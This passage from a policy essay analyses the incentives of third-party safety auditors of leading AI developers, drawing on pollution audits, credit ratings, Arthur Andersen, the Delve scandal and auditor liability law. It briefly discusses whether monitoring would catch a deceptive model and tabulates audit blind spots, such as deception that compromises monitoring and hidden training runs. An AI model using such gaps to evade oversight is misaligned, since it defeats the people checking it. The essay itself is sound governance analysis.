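Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test them separately. Two comparisons hint at the effects of accuracy pay and backchecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at a plant under the old system also began reporting more accurately at other plants under that system. Neither comparison was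 randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

There are also reasons to think the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor will still skip measurements that its fee doesn't cover. Without backchecks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If auditors are backchecked but not assigned, they still compete for clients, and a reputation for leniency still wins business. Most proposals for AI auditing would change only who pays the auditor or only who selects it, so the Gujarat result is weak evidence for any one of them.

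Smoke is also much easier to audit than AI risk. A particle reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method, so a second technician can check the first one's work. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked the same way. For example, a second team could rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the same model, with the same tools, and compare the scores. But an AI auditor must also judge whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, or whether the evidence supports a claim that the risk is low. No instrument can measure these things, and two competent, honest teams might disagree about them. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for predicting the checker's opinion rather than for being right.

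The misconduct may also be different. Gujarat's auditors made up data, which a repeat measurement exposes. An AI auditor under pressure is more likely to soften the emphasis of a report or leave out an awkward claim, as METR's account of its four-company pilot illustrates. A backcheck of such a report could find every number correct.

Finally, the experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, any of which could do the job. But AI auditors are few and specialised, and each needs weeks to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when it has to invest in learning about a client. That seems sensible, but a long assignment also gives the two sides time to become friendly.

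### Letting the users of a verdict pay for it

Another way to make auditors independent of the companies they audit is to charge the people who rely on the audits. Some credit rating agencies charge investors instead of the companies that issue the debt. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that an investor-paid agency and an issuer-paid agency gave to the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods could explain a constant gap, but would less easily explain one that widens with the business at stake.

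Investors have their own interests in the rating, however. A fund that already owns a bond loses money if the rating falls, and a fund that is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds could welcome a generous rating. Rating agencies also find it hard to charge investors for ratings that subscribers can pass on to others. In AI, the counterparts of investors are the hospitals, banks and government departments that buy access to models. They would pay to learn whether a model works safely for them, but they have much less reason to pay for an investigation of harm to other people.

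Governments have been slow to change who chooses the auditor. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured bonds, which are backed by pools of loans. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, only ordered regulators to study the idea, and they did not adopt it. Earlier, in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that out of its reform of company audits. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives to tell the truth.

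### A pooled fund and state assignment

The proposals for AI auditing differ in who would have the three powers that a client normally has.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund |
| State assignment | State officials | Probably the developer | State officials |
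| Philanthropy | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Donors | Donors, or the developer by ending access |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government, or the developer where access is voluntary |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premium | Insurer |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe the pooled fund in the most detail in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Their example rate of 0.05% came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending figures at the time. Donors could also contribute. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and would select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period and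 would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

Under this plan, an auditor that angers one developer keeps its income as long as the fund's managers ignore the complaint. In the earlier example, an auditor that served the six signatories of the White House accord equally had 17% of its income at stake with each. But if one fund pays for all six audits and the developers gain influence over it, the auditor could lose all of its income at once. The developers could push the fund in the same direction without conspiring, because they share an interest in audits that are cheap, quick and narrow. The auditor's protection therefore depends largely on whether contributions are compulsory, since a company that can stop paying can put pressure on the managers.

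If the state assigned auditors, someone the developers don't finance would choose them. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, CalMatters reported. It also recommended licensing the auditors. The panel's four members included Gillian Hadfield, an academic known for the idea that governments should license private regulators to oversee companies. The panel evidently expected developers to keep paying for audits, because it proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to a public computing service. A surcharge would make each hour of auditing more expensive, which would give developers a reason to buy less of it unless officials also set how much work an audit must include.

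Officials have interests of their own. A governor whose budget relies on taxes from AI companies may prefer lenient auditors, and one campaigning on the dangers of AI may prefer harsh ones. Drawing auditors by lot, as in Gujarat, would remove most of the officials' discretion. But with so few qualified organisations, a lottery might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's network security. Officials could draw separately for each speciality, but some draws would have only one or two entrants.

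Neither reform removes the personal conflicts of interest of the auditor's staff. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for a developer may still own its shares, and that others may hope for a job there later. An assessor who owns $2 million of a developer's stock has a financial reason to be lenient, no matter who pays the auditor.

Changing who pays the auditor also does not guarantee access. Gujarat's factories faced closure and the loss of water and electricity if they filed no audit, yet roughly 30% of those in the experiment filed none in a given year. An AI developer that can legally refuse an auditor entry keeps its strongest means of influence over the auditor, even if it has no control over the auditor's pay.

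### Philanthropy and the dispute over METR

METR is the best test of what donations can achieve, because it refuses money from developers and their employees, though it uses free access to their models. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, and brought in about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On 14 August 2026, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments, which is about four times as much and more than any single company would have contributed under Koivula and Tlaie's example. METR's *Updates* page lists risk assessments, investigating AI incidents and evaluating monitoring systems among the work the new money will fund.

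So donors can pay for at least one serious auditor. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie judged philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. It may still prove unpredictable, but METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR's main constraint is talent, not money. Business Standard reports that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In a forum post under the name elizabethbarnes, she explained that auditing is so expensive because METR has to compete with the developers for people who understand the latest safety research. A pooled fund or a state agency would face the same shortage.

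Some of those people come from the developers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that it had hired a senior economist who had last worked as a data scientist at OpenAI. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they also have friends at the companies they examine.

A public dispute over METR's independence began in September 2026, days after Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted. In a widely read post, newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from Anthropic shares was reaching METR. According to Bass, a stake belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn supported METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it.

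Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that they had not literally gone to his organisation. It is harder to assess whether Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving funds METR. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is named, but the list ends with "many others".

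Even if every link held, the incentive would be fairly weak. A foundation that owns shares in Anthropic gains when the company does well, but this would corrupt an audit only if the foundation cared more about the share price than about its charitable purpose, and METR knew this and acted on it. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. In its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, METR says it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

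METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. This disclosure gave critics better material than the donor chain did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) commends METR's candour but concludes that it is not a meaningful check. It argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

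The comparison with accountants is fair but limited. Independence rules forbid certain relationships without proof that they have biased anyone, because outsiders can rarely get that proof. Such rules are practical in accountancy because many accountants have no tie to any given client. If AI auditing adopted them now, they might exclude most of the people able to do the work. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. This seems to me the more serious complaint, because a change of donors would not fix it.

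Philanthropic funding also creates a bias towards what donors want to hear. People who fund research on catastrophic risk from AI may find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones. The reporting condition covers only hiding bad findings, but a donor-funded auditor could exaggerate them. A wide mix of donors reduces this danger. Committing funds for several years, before donors know what the auditor will find, would also help.

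### Government budgets

METR already receives some public money. It lists the AI Security Institute among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees rules for general-purpose AI. An auditor funded this way remains outside government, whereas the British and American testing institutes are part of their governments, which appoint their leaders, set their budgets and can close them.

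A government that wants its country's AI companies to win customers abroad may not welcome a damning report on one of them, and its defence and intelligence agencies may also depend on that company's models. Public inspectors can't be assumed to be the safe alternative to private auditors. Gujarat's High Court created the state's private audit system in 1996 to make up for the perceived failure of official inspections. Duflo and colleagues describe getting accurate information as a problem both in third-party reporting and within regulators themselves.

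### Insurance and the size of the loss

Liability insurance has a long connection with safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's technical inspection bodies, known as TÜV, to this association.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of auditors whom developers select and pay. An insurer that relies on a sloppy assessor charges too little for the policy and loses its own money when claims arrive, even if nobody traces the disaster back to a faulty audit. Insurers therefore want assessors who find problems, and they can raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer doesn't fix them.

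This reasoning is sound for ordinary harms. Suppose a model has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million of insured damage, and a good audit would halve that chance. The audit would save the insurer $2.5 million a year in expected claims and spare victims the same amount in expected damage.

Now suppose a flaw creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An audit that halves the chance prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the insurer only $5 million. A profit-seeking insurer won't spend more than $5 million on that audit, and it won't care whether the catastrophe would cost $100 billion or ten times as much. Raising the policy limit helps only up to the insurer's capital, because a bankrupt insurer can't pay the rest. (The gap is widest for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most, some of which would leave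 no one to make a claim.)

AI losses may also arrive together. One flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week, leaving an insurer without enough premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of AI exclusions in insurance policies and notes that insurers lack the data on how often losses occur, and how severe they are, that they need to set prices. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for US nuclear accidents. A backstop would help victims and might bring insurers back into the market, but it would also remove much of their reason to pay for a thorough audit, because they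 would no longer bear the worst losses.

Competition between insurers could also weaken assessments, because only a few developers need very large policies, and an insurer that insists on a strict assessor may lose a valuable customer to a rival with an easier one. Opinion shopping would then continue, with developers choosing among insurers instead of auditors. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. In an essay published by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, an employee of an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will spread good safety practice or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering", so the worry isn't limited to opponents of the idea. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what their assessors find, because the reports could help people who sue the developer.

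Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure against AI disasters. Developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. A government can survive losses that would bankrupt a private insurer, and it has reason to care about harm that no policy would cover. Trout recommends basing the fee on the effective computing power used in training. That would be easy to administer, but if the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same amount for runs of the same size. To reward safer developers, the government would have to adjust the fee for what auditors found, and it would then have to decide who the auditors should be.

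## Reputation as a check on auditors

Changing who pays an auditor reduces W, the term in the reporting condition for what a client can take away from the auditor. Reputation acts on the other side of the inequality. An auditor's work is valuable mainly because other people trust it, so if the auditor hides a flaw and the public finds out, it could lose business from every client at once. Credit rating agencies have long made this argument to their critics, saying they would not risk their reputation by being lax.

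### From a failed audit to lost clients

The penalty comes only at the end of a sequence of events, which can break off at any step.

1. An auditor misses or hides a flaw, and the flaw does visible damage. Many flaws never do, and a developer may keep an incident quiet.
2. Somebody traces the damage back to the audit. The auditor can reply that the flaw appeared later, lay outside the scope of its work, or would have escaped any test available at the time.
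3. The people who rely on audits begin to discount this auditor's word. They won't if they never read its reports, or if they only needed a certificate to complete a purchase.
4. Clients leave, because the auditor's approval no longer helps them win customers or raise money. They may stay if they must have an audit from somebody and the other auditors are no better.

Economists treat reputation as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other year after year. An auditor can take a one-off gain by pleasing a client, or give it up to protect its future profits. Honesty pays if those future profits are worth more than the one-off gain, after adjusting for how likely the auditor is to lose them and how soon.

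Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year and expects to do so indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those profits are worth $20 million today. The auditor finds a flaw, and the client will withdraw business worth $1.5 million if the auditor reports it.

| Assumption added (all figures invented) | Expected loss from hiding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Exposure is certain and immediate, and every client leaves | $20 million |
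| Only half of hidden flaws cause a visible failure | $10 million |
| Investigators trace one failure in five to the audit | $2 million |
| The failure comes five years later | $1.2 million |
| Only half of the business leaves | $0.6 million |

Weak attribution reduces this auditor's incentive to report the flaw more than delay does, but the auditor would still report it if there were no delay. Growth increases the incentive. If the auditor expected its profits to grow by 5% a year, the figure in the last row would be about $1.6 million, just enough to make reporting worthwhile again.

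AI auditing is growing fast, which should make an auditor's reputation more valuable. But Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a rating agency's reputation also depends on current fees, how often the things it rates fail, and competition for its analysts. A boom can raise the fees an auditor would lose today by being strict. An employee who hopes to join a developer in two years also has little stake in the auditor's reputation in five years.

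### Building a reputation and spending it

A good reputation can make leniency more tempting. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to examine the rating agencies' defence that concern for their reputation disciplines them. In the model, this holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it inflates ratings with certainty once its reputation is good enough.

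In theory, a new rating agency has to be strict because investors doubt it, and each accurate rating makes its next one more valuable. An agency that investors already trust gains little from one more accurate rating, while an issuer will pay well for its approval now.

A trusted agency may also survive its mistakes. Suppose investors are 95% confident that an agency is careful, and they believe that 5% of the products a careful agency approves will fail, against 15% for a careless one. After one failure, they should still be 86% confident. Had they started at 50%, the same failure would have cut their confidence to 25%. (These figures are invented and separate from the 2009 model.)

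Mathis and his co-authors showed that, other things equal, the three main agencies rated a rising share of subprime mortgage securities AAA over eight years. This fits their prediction, but growing optimism about house prices could have produced a similar rise.

*Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them, and they blame unsound ratings on regulators who wrote ratings into their rules. If Mathis et al. are right, the greatest danger comes from a specialist that earns all its income from auditing leading AI developers, and Accenture's large income from other work counts in its favour. If Cole and Cooley are right, the danger grows when a law makes audits compulsory, because a developer then needs a certificate whether or not anyone believes it.

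### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The collapse of Arthur Andersen is the usual evidence that a bad reputation can destroy an audit firm. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 amid a huge accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents about the Enron audit. Its indictment became public on 14 March, a jury convicted it in June, and it soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

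*Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after its admission, as would be expected if investors had stopped trusting its audits. The fall averaged about 2% across 284 clients, and 4% for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value*, 2002). The average loss was about $37 million per client, or more than $10 billion in total.

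Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, objected that other bad news had arrived in the same three days. Oil prices had dropped sharply, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients. These facts explained why Andersen's clients did worse than other companies, and why its Houston clients did worst of all. Two other Enron-related events also gave little support to a reputation effect. The objection undercuts the most persuasive part of the original result, the larger fall among Houston clients. That fall had looked like investors punishing the office at fault, but Houston is the centre of the American oil industry, so cheaper oil would produce the same pattern.

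Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) report in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* that share prices of Andersen's clients fell again when news of the indictment broke. But by then investors had a second reason to sell, because a convicted firm may not audit companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so every client faced the cost of quickly finding a new auditor.

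Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in his sample did not switch auditors until after the firm's indictment, which came nine weeks after the shredding became public. Those that left sooner were the most visible in the capital markets, with more press coverage, analysts and institutional shareholders, and more money recently raised from investors. Most of them went to another big firm. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* also reports that many clients kept Andersen until its audit practice closed, although a few dismissed it before they had found a replacement.

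Companies that waited nine weeks may still have cared about Andersen's reputation, since many were in the middle of their annual audit and could hardly change auditors before finishing it. Still, only a small and conspicuous minority left over reputation alone in that time. Clients left in large numbers when the state threatened Andersen's right to practise. Lawsuits were also mounting, and researchers can rarely separate the fear of litigation from damage to reputation in American cases, so some have studied audit scandals in Germany and Japan.

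### Why four firms are hard to punish

Andersen's collapse left four large firms. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013) reports that in 2010 these four did 67% of audits of listed American companies and collected more than 94% of the fees. About 95% of clients rehired the same auditor each year.

A large company that loses faith in its Big Four auditor has at most three comparable alternatives, and one of those may already sell it consulting that would compromise an audit. If all four firms have had scandals, switching between them adds little to the company's credibility. An auditor that knows this has less reason to fear losing clients after a scandal.

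Governments also hesitate to punish large audit firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the Big Four, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters that had helped clients evade $2.5 billion in tax. The Justice Department deferred prosecution instead of indicting the firm. Gerakos and Syverson think the department probably did so because it feared concentrating the market further. They estimate that the exit of one more firm would cost clients $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year in lost choice, plus $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion in higher fees.

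Leading AI developers have even fewer auditors to choose from. Anthropic has given only METR its highest level of access. If misconduct ruined METR's reputation, Anthropic would need months to bring another evaluator to the same level of access, and officials who wanted an audit by a fixed date would have a strong reason to excuse the misconduct.

### Who would punish an AI auditor

Audits are useful to business customers because few of them can test a model themselves, but these customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl contrasts them with building buyers, who want strict fire codes because they don't want their buildings to burn down. AI buyers don't bear the full risk of what they buy, and Scholl suspects that some would see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer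 was focusing on useful features.

Insurers have better reasons to read an audit closely, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, though only insurers willing to cover AI can do this. Investors can lose no more than their stake, so a catastrophe costing many times a developer's value is no worse for them than an ordinary bankruptcy. Governments have the broadest interest in safety, and they could refuse to buy unaudited models for hospitals or the military. But some developers are beyond the influence of any customer. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritise selling to businesses, or perhaps even releasing its systems.

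Even a motivated reader will struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a system, and then several agents working together. Readers therefore judge audits by what they can see. Mother Jones based its November 2026 criticism of OpenAI's embedded assessments on the terms OpenAI had set, because none of the assessments had produced findings yet. Restrictive terms are a sensible warning sign, but judging by them penalises the assessors that disclose their terms most fully and doesn't separate excellent work under poor conditions from bad work.

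Track records won't soon show customers which auditors are careful, because serious failures are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster from a missed flaw is 1% for a careful auditor and 2% for a careless one. Over ten years, the careful auditor has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance. A customer who initially thought an auditor was equally likely to be either would be only about 53% sure it was the careful one after ten clean years.

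By the time an AI system fails, it may have changed since the audit. Developers change safety filters, instructions and connected tools without replacing the underlying model, a problem that Brundage and his co-authors call "configuration drift". An audit can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor accused of missing a flaw can say, sometimes truthfully, that it tested a different configuration.

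A developer learns immediately how strict each auditor is. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models a "double reputation", in which a rating agency can be known to investors for accuracy and to issuers for leniency. An agency can most easily keep both reputations when its clients are few, deal with it repeatedly and see things the public does not, as is the case with AI developers. New auditors are especially exposed to pressure to be lenient. For example, an evaluator on Anthropic's lowest tier of access has to earn the company's trust before it can publish freely and start to build a public reputation.

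### Delve and the market for certificates

Security certificates give some evidence of how business buyers treat assurance. To win large customers, many software companies need a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how a supplier protects data, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that it promised would get companies through these audits in days instead of months. Its customers included AI companies.

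In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of fabricating evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending clients to firms that rubber-stamped the result. The accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, an account by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, says the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports and found conclusions filled in beforehand. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says 493 of them had nearly identical text, including the same typing error.

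Delve denies the accusations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said no sensitive data had been exposed, according to Infinity Compliance. The company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. SOC 2 reports follow a common format, so templates could explain much of the repeated wording, but they would not explain conclusions written before any testing, if that happened. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that he had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously.

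The commercial penalty came quickly. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and customers filed a class action. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including the AI companies Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rivals. (It also listed Lovable, an AI coding company, which has said that it is not a Delve customer.)

In the Delve case, the alleged defect was in the reports themselves, so anyone who compared them could see it and knew whom to blame, even without a data breach. Customers had been accepting such reports one at a time, and the alleged defect was exposed by a leak rather than a buyer's objection. If the allegations are true, many buyers wanted the document more than the assurance. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed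 certificates may be held liable.

DeepDelver describes the firms that signed the reports as little-known certification mills operating behind American fronts. Reputation is also a weak check on firms like that, because they have no reputation to protect and can reopen under a new name if they acquire a bad one.

### Making audits easier to judge

Safety audits of leading AI models are too few and too varied for anyone to spot a bad one by its repeated typing errors. Two proposals from 2026 would give readers a better way to judge audits. In January, Brundage et al. proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can establish.

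| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through an external interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and some access to model internals | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
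| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and verified hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has foreseen |

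They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

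A stated assurance level makes it easier to judge whether an auditor is to blame for a failure. If a developer published only its favourable test results and an AAL-2 auditor failed to notice, the auditor missed something it should have caught at that level. If the harm came from a secret model, an AAL-1 auditor has a fair defence. But stated levels also give auditors an incentive to choose a low level and use its exclusions as an excuse, and a hurried buyer may treat any level as a pass. The levels describe an auditor's access and effort but not its honesty, and an auditor with full access can still hide what it finds.

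On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on standards for evaluators. It had more than 100 signatories at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The total later passed 200. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They also say that no developer should own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.

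These conditions let outsiders fault an auditor without waiting for a disaster. For instance, Accenture's wider partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the rule against other significant business. But nobody enforces the letter, and evaluators have little power to insist on its conditions. Conrad Stosz chairs the forum and is head of governance at Transluce, which two months later accepted a ban on publishing any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Transluce disclosed the ban, in line with the letter. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends that professional associations go further by vetting their members, investigating complaints and expelling those who break the rules.

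The letter's most useful condition for reputation may be that developers should embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If two teams examine the same model and only one reports a serious flaw, readers have a reason to question one of them within weeks, before anyone has been hurt. This works only if the teams reach their conclusions separately and the developer can't edit out the disagreement.

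## Lawsuits against auditors

A single injured party can sue an auditor, whereas a bad reputation reduces an auditor's business only when many customers lose faith in it. A lawsuit can also force the auditor to hand over its working papers, which may show whether it missed a flaw or hid one. In the reporting condition, the threat of a lawsuit is pL × L, the chance of having to pay multiplied by the cost. The law treats the possible plaintiffs very differently.

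| Who sues | Usual claim | What they must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | Breach of contract or professional negligence | The auditor did less than it promised, or less than a competent professional would, and this caused a loss | The client lied to the auditor or caused the loss itself; the contract limits damages |
| An investor | Securities fraud, or a false statement in a share offering | For fraud, a false public statement that the auditor knew was false or made recklessly, and a resulting loss; for an offering, mainly that the statement was false | The client fooled the auditor too; the statement was the client's; the auditor investigated properly |
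| A business that used the model | Negligent misrepresentation | The auditor meant this business, or a small group it belongs to, to rely on the report, and the report carelessly misled it | The auditor wrote the report for somebody else |
| An injured stranger | Negligence | The auditor took on work that protects other people from physical harm and did it carelessly, which led to the injury | The auditor owed the stranger no duty; a careful audit would not have prevented the harm |

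An auditor's client has the simplest claim against it but the least reason to complain about leniency. A developer can hardly sue over a favourable report it pressed for. In financial audit, many client claims come after the client has collapsed, when a liquidator takes over and looks for a solvent party to sue.

A healthy developer is more likely to sue an auditor for revealing too much. If an auditor publishes a finding in breach of its confidentiality terms, the developer can sue without waiting for a disaster or tracing its cause. This threat adds to W, so private lawsuits can also push an auditor towards silence.

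### Why courts limit claims for financial loss

American and British courts have long been wary of making auditors pay everyone who loses money by trusting them. The leading case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares relied on the certificate and lent the importer money. But the importer was insolvent, and its books included more than $700,000 in fictitious sales. A jury found the accountants negligent and awarded Ultramares about $187,000.

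Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the court, rejected the negligence claim because he feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court ordered a new trial on fraud, because an accountant who certifies books without a genuine belief in them may be dishonest rather than just careless.

Cardozo's distinction corresponds to the two factors in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. An auditor that fails to find a flaw may be negligent, while one that finds it and certifies the client anyway commits something closer to fraud. The law is therefore harsher on concealment, as it should be. But a plaintiff who has only the report usually can't tell which happened.

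In *Bily v. Arthur Young*, a 1992 California case, investors sued an auditor over the accounts of Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. Arthur Young had approved 1982 accounts that showed a small operating profit, but according to the investors' expert the company had lost more than $3 million. The investors had bought in before a planned share offering and lost their money when Osborne went bankrupt in 1983. The California Supreme Court held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, so the investors could not recover on that ground. Other people can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor knew that they, or a narrow group they belong to, were meant to rely on the report. A wider group can sue for fraud.

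The court gave three reasons for limiting auditors' liability. The client prepares the accounts and the auditor only checks them, so the auditor could face liability far out of proportion to its fault. Investors and lenders can protect themselves by making their own enquiries or negotiating for a report addressed to them. The court also doubted that wider liability would produce better audits, and thought it might make them more expensive and harder to get.

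Britain's House of Lords had ruled similarly two years earlier in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo already held shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and bought the rest after seeing its accounts. The accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The judges asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the auditor and the claimant had a close enough relationship, and whether imposing a duty of care would be fair, just and reasonable. Caparo lost because the law requires company audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not to guide anyone's decision to buy shares.

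Under these rules, a bank that buys access to a model after reading a safety report on the developer's website probably can't sue the auditor for negligence. The bank would have a stronger case if the auditor had addressed the report to it, knowing how it would use the report. The argument that users can protect themselves is weaker in AI than in lending, since no customer can insist on inspecting a developer's internal models. But Cardozo's fear of unlimited claims is better founded in AI, because millions of people may use the same model.

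### Physical injury

Courts are more willing to let strangers sue when carelessness injures a person. The usual American starting point is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1965. It applies to anyone who takes on a service for somebody else that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If they perform it carelessly and physical harm results, they are liable in any of these situations:

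- Their carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- They had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on their work.

The section covers unpaid services as well as paid ones, so refusing fees would not by itself protect METR.

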